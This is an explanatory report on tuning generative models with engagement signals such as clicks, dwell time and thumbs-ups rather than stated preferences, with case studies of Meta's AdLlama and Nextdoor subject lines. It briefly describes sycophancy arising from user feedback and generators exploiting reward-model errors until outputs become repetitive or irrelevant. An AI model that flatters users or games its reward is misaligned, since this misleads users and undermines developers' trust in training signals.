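# Training generative models on engagement signals rather than stated user preferences

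## What engagement signals and stated preferences are

A generator is a model that produces new content, such as an image, an advertisement or a chat reply. After initially training it on large amounts of existing material, developers tune it towards outputs that score well on some measure of what people want. That measure can be based on stated preferences, which are what people say they want when they answer a survey, compare two outputs or give an instruction. It can also be based on engagement signals, which are logged behaviours, such as clicks, replies or return visits, that developers take as evidence of what users want. Both are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for what people want, and tuning on one can lead a generator to produce different outputs than tuning on the other.

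In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her manager has passed her over for promotion and that she wants to resign. One reply sympathises, agrees that the manager has behaved badly, and asks what else he has done. Another suggests that she ask for the promotion criteria in writing, drafts a short email for her, and points out that resigning is easier with a second offer in hand. Users in her position send an average of six further messages after the sympathetic reply and two after the practical one. A week later, most say they would recommend the practical reply to a friend.

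A developer who rewards follow-up messages will train the model towards sympathy, while one who asks users for feedback a week later will train it towards the email draft. We can't tell from the log alone which developer is right, since six messages could come from someone who needed to talk and two from someone who gave up. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI leaned towards the second approach, writing that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is also a behavioural signal.

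### From dwell time to hindsight

It is therefore more useful to order the signals by how much thought the user has usually given to the output's quality before producing the signal. A simple split between behaviour and opinion is too coarse.

| Signal | What the user does | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Stays on an output before leaving it | Confusing text, an interruption |
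| Click | Opens or selects an item | Curiosity, a prominent position on the screen |
| Reply | Writes another message | Anger, a first answer that failed |
| Return visit | Comes back after a set period | Habit, lack of an alternative |
| Thumbs-up | Rates one output just after reading it | Pleasure at hearing agreement |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two outputs | Length, formatting, a strong opening line |
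| Survey answer | Responds to a question | The wording and timing of the question |
| Judgement in hindsight | Assesses the output once its results are known | Faulty memory, good or bad luck |

Return visits are the hardest signal to classify. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, defines engagement as an action on a particular item. It treats retention separately, as a measure of the active choice to use a platform. Coming back the next week is arguably a more considered act than clicking, but it is a response to the whole product, and nobody can tell which of forty replies brought the user back.

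Some evidence supports this ordering of the lower rungs. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treated the value of a tweet to its reader as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimated it from the behaviour of millions of Twitter users. To anchor the estimates, they assumed that people do not value a tweet if they press "See less often" after seeing it. They found that a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. Participants in a workshop convened by Cunningham and colleagues reported a similar pattern, in which longer comments and bookmarks were better for long-term retention than quick reactions. However, retention is the platform's measure of value.

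Engagement signals can be informative even when they involve little deliberation. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, a 2026 paper on people comparing two chatbot replies, models given only the query and the text of the replies predicted the preferred one with an accuracy of about 0.55, barely better than chance, regardless of model size. Features based on how long the person's gaze and mouse rested on each side were among the strongest predictors, because people tended to spend more time on the reply they liked. This supports using dwell time to predict a choice made in the same sitting, but doesn't show whether the person would make the same choice a week later.

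Raw counts need careful interpretation because they partly measure exposure. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) used votes on answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked answers only against others to the same question, since answers to a popular question tend to collect more votes. For similar reasons, researchers who learn from clicks often treat them as relative judgements between items. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) also raises the possibility that some behaviour, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, comes later and reflects the consequences of a choice. A return is a logged action, but it may reflect as much hindsight as a survey response.

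Research on search and recommendation commonly uses an older division of feedback into implicit (clicks, viewing time) and explicit (ratings, reports). This division has become harder to apply because, as *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) points out, users now click, skip and linger on purpose to steer their feeds. Logs don't show which clicks were deliberate. Replies also blur the division, because they can contain criticism in plain words. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) extracted such feedback from two large collections of chatbot conversations and tested whether a model improved when trained on what the feedback said as well as on whether it was positive or negative. This training helped on short benchmark questions written by people, but not on longer, more complex ones.

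Stated preferences have faults of their own. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, note that people choose differently when the same options are presented as losses instead of gains, and that their answers depend on when they are asked, which raises the question of which answer should count. They cite one proposal, that a good outcome is one the chooser would be satisfied with in retrospect, after gaining the relevant knowledge and experience. This report uses "endorsement" in a similar sense, to mean what a user approves of on reflection, knowing the consequences. User welfare is a separate concept, meaning how well the person's life goes as a result. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, fulfilled desires or certain objective goods, and on most of these views someone could endorse a reply that harmed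 them.

### The border case of the thumbs-up

A thumbs-up belongs in the middle of the table, between engagement signals and stated preferences. It resembles a stated preference because the user gives it deliberately. But the user gives it within moments, before trying the advice and usually without seeing an alternative, so "in-the-moment rating" is a fair name for it. The user also isn't answering a precise question, so a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or that it was what the user hoped to hear.

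Very few users press feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 0.6% of turns, and that about 2% of conversations contained a rating. *UXBench* (2026) counts 65 dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions, compared with 10,337 cases of users repeating themselves and 4,773 of users rephrasing a request. A model developer who relies on buttons therefore hears from a small, self-selected group that is probably not typical of users.

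Developers also treat this feedback much like clicks, collecting it from live traffic and feeding it into training in bulk. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. When this goes far enough, the result is sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests.

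### How a reward tunes a generator

Developers train models on engagement signals and stated preferences in largely the same way. They start with a pretrained model, which for text is one that has learned to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. Next, developers build a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. Finally, the fine-tuned model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

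Reward models usually learn from pairs. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the output that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, assumes that the probability of preferring $y_w$ depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

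Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Only differences matter, so a high score never certifies that an output is good. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point about the data: the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on display, and all of them may be wrong. Engagement data often lacks the pair altogether, because a user normally sees one reply and either continues or leaves. In that situation developers can train a classifier to predict the event and use the predicted probability as the score.

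With a reward in hand, the generator's training has the following objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ for a prompt $x$, and $D$ is the collection of prompts. The first term is the average reward that the generator's own outputs earn. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the generator as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Developers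 include the penalty because a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it learned from, and without the penalty the generator will find other outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either of the two replies about the promotion, and a reward model trained on follow-up messages scores the sympathetic one one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model writes the sympathetic reply about 2.7 times as often as the practical one. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes it about 22,000 times as often. A reward model trained on the survey a week later could reverse that gap, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the tuned model would then almost never write the sympathetic reply. A modest difference between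 two signals can therefore become a near-total difference in behaviour if the developer chooses a small $\beta$.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the generator's probabilities, then substitutes that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. Training raises the probability of each preferred output relative to the rejected output in its pair, measuring both against the reference model. $\beta$ has the same role as before. DPO needs these pairs, so a developer who has only clicks on single items must first construct them.

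Rejection sampling is a cruder method in which the generator produces several outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one, either to serve to the user or to add to the data for another round of fine-tuning. Because the method only selects from outputs the generator can already produce, a single round with a few samples changes the model less than long reinforcement learning can.

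### Selecting and generating

Most of what is known about engagement as a training target comes from recommender systems, which choose from existing items. *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) presents this as a limitation because it assumes that a suitable item exists for every user at every moment. A generator avoids this limit because it can make an image or a paragraph to fit one person's tastes.

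Generating content instead of selecting it also removes a safeguard, because a recommender optimised for clicks can show nothing more clickable than what people have already written. Writers do adapt to what a feed rewards, but that takes time, and they may have other aims. A generator can adapt within a single training run. It also has far more possible outputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows roughly $10^{470}$ replies of 100 fragments, and tuning shifts probability towards whichever of them the reward favours, including some that no person would have thought to write. When a reply is written for one user, there is also no record of how other people responded to it.

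Most "generative recommenders" select existing items rather than create new ones. They borrow the architecture of language models, but they predict the next item in a user's history and output an identifier from a fixed catalogue. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) applies its label "Gen-RecSys" even more broadly, to any combination of generative AI and recommendation, so the name alone does not show whether a system creates anything.

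A bad reward can do harm even when a recommender chooses from a fixed catalogue. In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) found that their learned reward model predicted ratings no better than each item's average did. DPO and a standard reinforcement-learning method optimised hard for its scores, and recommendation quality collapsed. Still, the worst such a system can do is choose badly from the existing items.

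### From ranked feeds to live traffic

Search engines used clicks early on as a sign of relevance. Social feeds later adopted predicted engagement as their main ranking criterion, and Instagram and Twitter both moved away from chronological order in 2016. Ranking this way does increase engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that when experiments in 2020 gave users a mostly chronological feed, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, although the ordinary feeds also used many signals other than engagement. Platforms also learned early that the choice of signal matters. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. It lost clicks in the short run but reported higher retention in the long run.

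Language model developers instead used stated human preferences. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) credits Christiano and colleagues with pioneering this approach, and OpenAI's InstructGPT with popularizing the full procedure. The preferences came mainly from paid annotators following detailed written instructions. Collecting them this way is slow and expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks.

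Once generators had large numbers of users, developers could collect feedback from them more cheaply. Chat applications began to show some users two answers and ask which was better. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures for each request, and Lambert describes companies of this kind using the user's choice as training data. Other developers turned to signals that involve less deliberation, such as clicks on suggested queries and whether a user continued the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chatbots improved repeatedly in live service, describes models that predict a range of such signals. Its developers ended up relying on two, the probability that the user continues and the probability of a thumbs-up, and used them only to pick training examples by rejection sampling. They left open the question of how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

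## How clicks and dwell time are turned into a reward

An engagement reward is computed from a log with two kinds of record. An impression records which user saw which output and when, and an event records something the user did, such as clicking, scrolling or closing the window. To turn these records into a reward, engineers have to match events to impressions, throw out records they don't trust, correct for other influences on the behaviour, and decide which outputs to compare. Each step involves a judgement about what the behaviour means, and that judgement affects the reward.

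### From the log to training pairs

Matching clicks to impressions requires a time limit, which an engineer has to choose. If a user taps an advertisement a minute after it appears, the click clearly belongs to that impression. If he leaves the page open and taps it hours later, the limit determines whether the training data contain a click or a non-click. A useful impression record also includes the output's position on the screen, the version of the model that wrote it, and the probability with which the system chose to show it, because later corrections depend on them.

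Engineers then usually filter out bot traffic, accidental taps, and outputs that too few people have seen. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) kept only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) worked on notification emails at the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor and dropped posts sent fewer than 300 times. They also considered dropping pairs of nearly identical subject lines, but kept them because lines that differed by a single emoji sometimes got different numbers of clicks.

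Requiring a minimum number of impressions before a text is used for training can exclude weak or unlucky texts, because many delivery systems give more impressions to texts that earn early clicks. The reward model then learns mostly from texts that did reasonably well.

Position on the screen can change a click-through rate (CTR) more than the wording does. In an invented example, text A appears at the top of a page and text B appears further down. Each gets 1,000 impressions, and A gets 45 clicks while B gets 24. If 90% of visitors notice the top slot and 30% notice the lower one, A's rate among people who noticed it is 5% and B's is 8%, so correcting for position reverses the ranking. Engineers can estimate each slot's effect by occasionally shuffling the order at random and checking how clicks on the same text change. A visible tally of likes also needs a correction, because dividing clicks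 by impressions doesn't remove the advantage it gives popular texts.

Random assignment makes most of these corrections unnecessary. In an A/B test, Nextdoor sent two groups of users the same post under different subject lines, so neither line had a better position or an audience more likely to click. The drawback is that one group receives the worse line.

Dwell time also depends on where a reply appears. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, people who compared two chatbot replies side by side read the left one faster than the right. They concentrated on the opening words of the right reply, while in the left reply they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines.

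Even accurate click-through rates (CTRs) aren't comparable across products. People click on restaurant ads and property ads at very different rates whatever the wording, so a reward model trained on raw CTRs could predict them well just from whether an ad was for a restaurant. The usual remedy is to compare only texts that advertise the same product with the same image, title and target audience.

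The main distortion in video watch data comes from length. Someone who watches 8 seconds of a 10-second clip has seen 80% of it, while a minute of a five-minute clip is only 20%. Ranking by percentage watched therefore favours short videos, and ranking by seconds watched favours long ones. *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes several remedies, including ranking each video only against others of similar length and counting the share of viewers who continue past five seconds. The paper uses the five-second measure, with Snapchat data averaged over more than 2,000 viewers per video.

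These remedies lose information. *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that normalising can discard the absolute watch time, and that sorting videos into length bands creates artificial jumps at the edges of the bands. On Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, the paper found a large cluster of watch times near zero from people swiping past, and for some videos another cluster from replays. Viewers of a film compilation tended to leave at scene changes.

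Watch time also depends on users' habits. *FlowTime* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes some users who either skip at once or watch to the end and others who hover, so the same interest produces quite different watch times. Correcting only for video length leaves these habits in the reward. The equivalent correction for written replies divides reading time by the number of words, and the same objections apply.

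Once the rates are comparable, engineers can turn them into pairs by labelling the text with the higher CTR as preferred. Some also require a minimum difference between the two rates. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey, describes a 2020 system that paired two texts from the same ad group only if their CTRs differed by more than 10%, and Zeng and colleagues also used a 10% margin. A pair normally records only which text had the higher CTR, so doubling the clicks counts the same as raising them by a tenth unless the engineer gives some pairs more weight.

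The alternative is to predict the click directly. *Interactor* (2026) describes a system that writes descriptions for search ads, with a click model that takes the user, the ad and the description as input. The model's predicted CTR was about 4% too high overall. Its AUC was above 0.7, so it scored a random clicked impression higher than a random unclicked one more than 70% of the time. But a model can reach an AUC like this largely by recognising users who click a lot and products that many people want, without learning much about wording. Training a generator requires a model that can order similar texts, and Jiang and colleagues found that predicting CTR directly produced a model that was worse at this.

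### How many impressions a comparison needs

CTRs on advertisements are often only 2% or 3%, and at that level chance has a large influence on which text wins. Suppose that text A has a true CTR of 2.0% and text B has 2.1%. An engineer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two texts are in fact equal. The standard formula for the number of impressions per text is

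$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_B - p_A)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0206)}{0.001^2} \approx 315{,}000$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution for a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. The result depends mostly on the squared difference in the denominator. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes only about 1,100 impressions per text.

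Few texts ever get 315,000 impressions. With 1,000 impressions each, A should receive about 20 clicks and B about 21. The standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.0402} \approx 6.3$ clicks, so B's expected lead of one click is only about 0.16 standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, B shows the higher CTR about 56% of the time, with ties broken at random. At 2,000 impressions, the minimum that Jiang and colleagues set, this rises only to 59%.

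A 10% margin doesn't help much when samples are small. Suppose two subject lines each go to 300 people and have the same true click rate of 5%. Their observed rates will differ by more than 10% by chance in roughly three cases out of four, and the label in those cases will be arbitrary.

A reward model can still learn from these noisy labels because it trains on many pairs. A wrong label is about as likely to favour one style as another, so a pattern such as "texts that open with a question do slightly better" can still emerge from millions of pairs. But the noise limits measured accuracy. If only 56% of the labels are right, a reward model that always identified the better text would agree with only 56% of them. The reward will reflect large or common effects of wording long before subtle ones.

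Developers can use impressions more efficiently by adjusting how they divide traffic among candidates as results come in. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) includes simulations of one such method, Thompson sampling, which shows each candidate about in proportion to its estimated probability of being the best. With 30 candidates and a growing number of impressions, this raised the open rate per impression above that of the best human-written text, while dividing the impressions equally left it near the human average. Thompson sampling works well for finding a winner, but it is poorly suited to collecting training pairs because weak candidates get too few impressions for a reliable rate.

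### What a click, a pause or a silence can mean

More impressions reduce noise but not ambiguity, because even a million people can click on a headline out of curiosity and all be disappointed. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, cites laboratory studies of news reading and Spotify listening in which people disliked half of what they had clicked on. Their fuller paper, *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022), cites another study in which older users' click-through rate was more than three times that of younger users. A reward that counts every click equally would therefore give more weight to the tastes of people who click readily.

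Many companies try to make clicks a more reliable signal by counting only those after which the user stays for at least 30 seconds. Maghakian and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on the page's topic, readability and length. Readability is a particular problem because clear writing can take less time to read. A user may spend four minutes on a chatbot's recipe because she is about to cook it or because the quantities don't add up, and a dwell-time reward would be the same in both cases. Mouse movements are also ambiguous, because what looks like attention partly reflects the length of the reply. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, the mouse followed the gaze closely only when replies were long enough that people had to scroll.

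A session that ends without any reaction from the user is hard to interpret. One user asks how long to boil an egg, reads "seven minutes" and closes the app. Another asks the same question, gets a long explanation of food safety and closes the app in irritation. The first session succeeded and the second failed, but the log may contain nothing that distinguishes them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe this problem with a simple formula, using copying as the example. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user liked a reply, $T$ be 1 if the user was going to act on her opinion at all, and $Y$ be 1 if the log shows a copy. Then $Y = Y^* \cdot T$, so a missing copy can mean dislike, inaction or both. If $q$ is the probability that the user likes a reply and $t$ is the probability that she acts, and the two are independent for a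 given reply, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y^*=1 \mid Y=0) = \frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}$$

Suppose users like 70% of factual answers and 70% of conversational replies, but copy 80% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational replies they like. Among the replies they didn't copy, they liked 32% of the factual ones and 69% of the conversational ones. A developer who counted every uncopied reply as a failure would give factual answers an average score of 0.56 and conversational replies 0.035, even though users liked both equally often. Training would then push the generator, where it had a choice, towards text that people tend to copy.

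To correct for this, Wang and colleagues train two estimators together, one for liking and one for acting, and use them to divide each uncopied reply among the possible explanations. They prove that the resulting objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the log shows only the product of the two. A copy rate of 56% fits 70% liking and 80% acting just as well as the reverse. The method learned accurate reward models in tests on three existing preference datasets, where they knew the preferences and simulated the copying. A developer with a real log usually has no known preferences to check the estimates against. The formula also assumes that users copy only replies they like, which excludes a user who copies a bad reply to show a friend how bad it is.

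It may be simpler to ask some people what they thought and learn how their behaviour relates to their answers. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* does this with stated preferences from 59 paid workers. Adding gaze and mouse features raised the accuracy of predicted preferences to 64%, and training on those predictions nearly tripled the quality improvement from direct preference optimisation across eight language models. A developer could in principle use this kind of preference predictor for users who never rate anything. But the workers had to ask at least three questions and stay for at least 90 seconds, so a model can't learn from their data what it means when someone leaves early.

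### Inferring the reward behind the feedback

Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) tries to infer what feedback means without assuming in advance that, for example, a click is good. Xie and colleagues introduced it in 2021, inspired by brain–computer interfaces. The learner observes a user $x$, picks an item $a$ and receives feedback $y$, but never observes the user's satisfaction $r$. No method can recover $r$ without some assumption about how it relates to $y$. Maghakian and colleagues assume that each user expresses satisfaction, indifference or dissatisfaction in the same way for every item, though this may vary between users.

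If that is right, the item can affect the feedback only through the user's satisfaction. Any feedback that helps identify the item must then contain information about satisfaction, so the method trains a model to guess from the feedback which item the user saw. Suppose the system shows one of ten images at random to a woman who clicks on nearly everything. After she clicks, each image still has a probability of about 10%, so the click carries no information. If she saves the image, the model may give the one she saw a probability of 40%. The method infers that a user has reacted whenever the probability more than doubles.

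The factor of two comes from a further assumption, that users are indifferent more than half of the time when the system chooses at random. Assuming also that the feedback identifies $r$ without error, Bayes' rule for an indifferent user gives

$$P(a \mid y, x) = \frac{P(r=0 \mid a, x)\,P(a \mid x)}{P(r=0 \mid x)} < 2\,P(a \mid x)$$

because the numerator is at most $P(a \mid x)$ and the denominator is more than one half. A probability above twice the starting value therefore rules out indifference. Real systems rarely choose at random, so the method gives more weight to logged items that the system was unlikely to show, which imitates a random choice.

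Maghakian and colleagues tested a reward based on two hidden user states, satisfied or not, on an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. It could detect that a user had reacted but not whether she was pleased, so it treated every strong reaction as satisfaction. Compared with the company's hand-tuned reward, it increased dislikes by 34% (95% confidence interval 14% to 56%) and reduced likes by 5%. They then added a third state for dissatisfaction and specified that pressing the dislike button is always negative. The new version performed about as well as the hand-tuned reward, with confidence intervals for clicks, likes and dislikes that all included no difference.

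The researchers also compared the three-state version of IGL with a policy that learned from clicks alone. Relative to a common baseline, IGL received 8% fewer dislikes (interval 4.5% to 11%), while the click policy received 31% more (23% to 35%) and slightly fewer clicks. This is good evidence that a click is a poor reward on its own, but weaker evidence that IGL identifies true satisfaction, because the method needed the dislike button, an in-the-moment rating, to distinguish pleasure from annoyance, and the researchers could judge the result only by clicks, likes and dislikes.

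Applying IGL to generators is harder. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gives the first performance guarantees for the personalised version, but only for single-step choices. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantees to several steps in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, with chatbots as a motivating case. They assume that satisfaction depends on the final response and that the earlier steps have no separate effect on the feedback. This may not hold when, for example, a user gets the right answer only after four wrong ones.

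Their guarantee also improves slowly, because the bound on the average shortfall per conversation falls with the fourth root of the number of conversations. A tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem and a set of user bookings, not on a chatbot. A model can guess which of ten images someone saw, but not which of an enormous number of possible replies, so a chatbot developer would probably have to restrict the choice to a few candidate replies or styles.

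### AdLlama

Advertising text is a simpler case because advertisers want clicks or something that clicks lead to. Meta offers advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests variations on the ad text they have written. They can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and each ad can have up to five texts. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate a curated set of rewritten ads. Jiang and colleagues then built AdLlama using "reinforcement learning with performance feedback", in which the reward comes from the click-through rates of past ads instead of from human raters.

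Their data came from an older feature that let advertisers test several human-written texts for the same ad. This gave them about 7 million pairs with the same image, title and targeting criteria but different body text. They attribute the difference in click-through rate within each pair to the text. That is reasonable but not certain, because the feature also shifts delivery towards better-performing texts, and two texts with the same targeting criteria can still reach different people.

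The reward model picked the text with the higher CTR in about 57% of pairs that it hadn't trained on. This result is hard to judge because the measured CTRs are noisy. It would be near the highest achievable accuracy if most pairs had CTRs as close, and as few impressions, as the example of 2.0% against 2.1%, but it would be weak if many pairs had large differences or far more impressions.

The team then used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train the generator, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat that had already learned to imitate curated ads. They added a length penalty to the usual objective because the generator tended to write longer and longer ads. The score kept rising with training, but eventually the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The system was meant to replace human raters, but the team still used a small number of human judgements, along with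 a second reward model trained on different data, to decide when to stop training.

The experiment ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and included 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each one either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. The confidence intervals below follow from the standard errors that Jiang and colleagues report.

| Outcome per advertiser | Effect of AdLlama | 95% confidence interval |
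|---|---|---|
| CTR, adjusted for advertiser characteristics | +6.7% | +0.7% to +13.2% |
| Ad variations created | +3.1 (from 16.8 to 19.9) | +2.1 to +4.1 |
| Ads created | +0.04 | −0.33 to +0.41 |

AdLlama's effect on click-through rate (CTR) is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The unadjusted pooled CTR was 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, a relative gap of 13%, about twice the adjusted estimate. Advertisers using AdLlama received more clicks, with no detectable change in impressions.

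The effect on advertisers' behaviour is clearer. Advertisers using AdLlama made about the same number of ads but more variations of each, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that they were more satisfied with the suggestions, though nobody asked them. The extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, so some of the increase in clicks could come from that choice instead of from better writing. Since both groups had an AI model, the experiment didn't test whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

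The only thing the experiment measured about the people who saw the ads was whether they clicked. Jiang and colleagues describe click-through rate as a stand-in for purchases, which they considered too rare to train on. They didn't report whether readers bought anything, found the ad accurate or regretted the click. They leave the diversity of ads across the platform to future work.

A click reward may harm qualities it doesn't measure. *RELATE* (2026) studied another system for advertising text. Adding a reward for clicks and conversions to the reward for structural quality improved the business metrics but reduced the ads' diversity and semantic quality. Separate rewards for diversity and semantic quality recovered some of the loss, but the business metrics then improved more slowly.

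### Subject lines at Nextdoor

Nextdoor emails its users individual posts from their neighbourhood. It used to take the subject line from the first few words of the post, and Zeng and colleagues wanted to know if a language model could do better. At first it did worse. ChatGPT's subject line "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" received only 56% of the clicks of the original, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". Zeng and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's line looked like marketing. People may also have opened the email with the original subject line just to find out what the petition was for.

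They used the results of these tests as training data. After filtering, about 50,000 examples remained, and ChatGPT's line had won in 40% of them. They fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model on these examples to serve as the reward model. Their best version scored each line separately, although Meta had found that pairs work better. It still had the main benefit of pairs, because its training labels came from comparisons between two lines for the same post.

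This reward model picked the winning line 66.85% of the time. An off-the-shelf GPT-3.5 model did so 42.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that the lines it rated as engaging were often not the ones users clicked. A fairer baseline is a rule that always keeps the post's own words. If the test data had the same mix as the training data, that rule would have been right about 60% of the time, so the reward model's advantage would be about seven percentage points.

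Nextdoor used rejection sampling with only two candidates for each post, the original opening words and one line from ChatGPT. When the system chose ChatGPT's line, it was right 67% of the time, judged by users' clicks, but it found only 37% of the cases in which that line was the winner. Since ChatGPT's line won for 40% of posts, these figures imply that the system chose it for only about 22%. Much of the system's success therefore came from keeping the post's own words when they were the better choice.

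Compared with always using the opening words, the A/B tests gave these changes in sessions, or visits to the network:

| How the system wrote the subject line | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, writing from scratch | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT, told to extract a phrase from the post | −2.8% |
| The same, with the reward model choosing between ChatGPT's line and the opening words | +1% |

The final system also increased weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Zeng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for any of these figures, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller ones are. Choosing from more ChatGPT candidates raised the reward model's scores but brought no clear further gain in live tests. Zeng and colleagues think a technical problem with that experiment may be the reason.

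They also tried fine-tuning a generator on the winning lines. The reward model scored the generator's output at least as high as the opening words in 84% of cases, but in most of those cases the generator had copied the opening words. They decided not to use the generator.

The A/B tests measured clicks, visits and revenue, but not whether people were glad they had opened the email, whether they unsubscribed, or whether they trusted the next one less. For example, the reward model correctly predicted that users would click more on the subject line "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" than on the original, "Good morning neighbors." Some of those users may have wanted to offer a lift and others to gossip, and the post's author may not have wanted that sentence in her neighbours' inboxes.

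A companion paper, *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), states that for engagement tasks "there is no evaluation challenge because we can use user engagement metrics". This is true only if engagement is the goal. If a subject line tells someone everything she needs to know, she has no reason to click, and not clicking counts against the line.

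## Image generators trained on clicks and likes

Developers can use clicks to train a model that generates pictures in much the same way as one that writes subject lines, but pictures add some difficulties. Someone who clicks on an ad may be responding to the price, the brand or the caption rather than the picture, and the log doesn't record which. Advertisers also need part of the picture to stay exactly the same. In a shoe ad, for example, the generator must not alter the shoes.

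Much of this work uses Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. Developers can therefore change the pictures by tuning the model or changing the prompts.

### EngageNet and the likes on brand tweets

*Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2025) used Twitter likes as its signal. The team, based largely at Adobe, collected 168 million tweets that companies had posted between 2007 and January 2023, and filtered them down to about 840,000 images. They rescaled the likes within each account from 0 to 100, so that a small brand's best picture could score as high as Gucci's.

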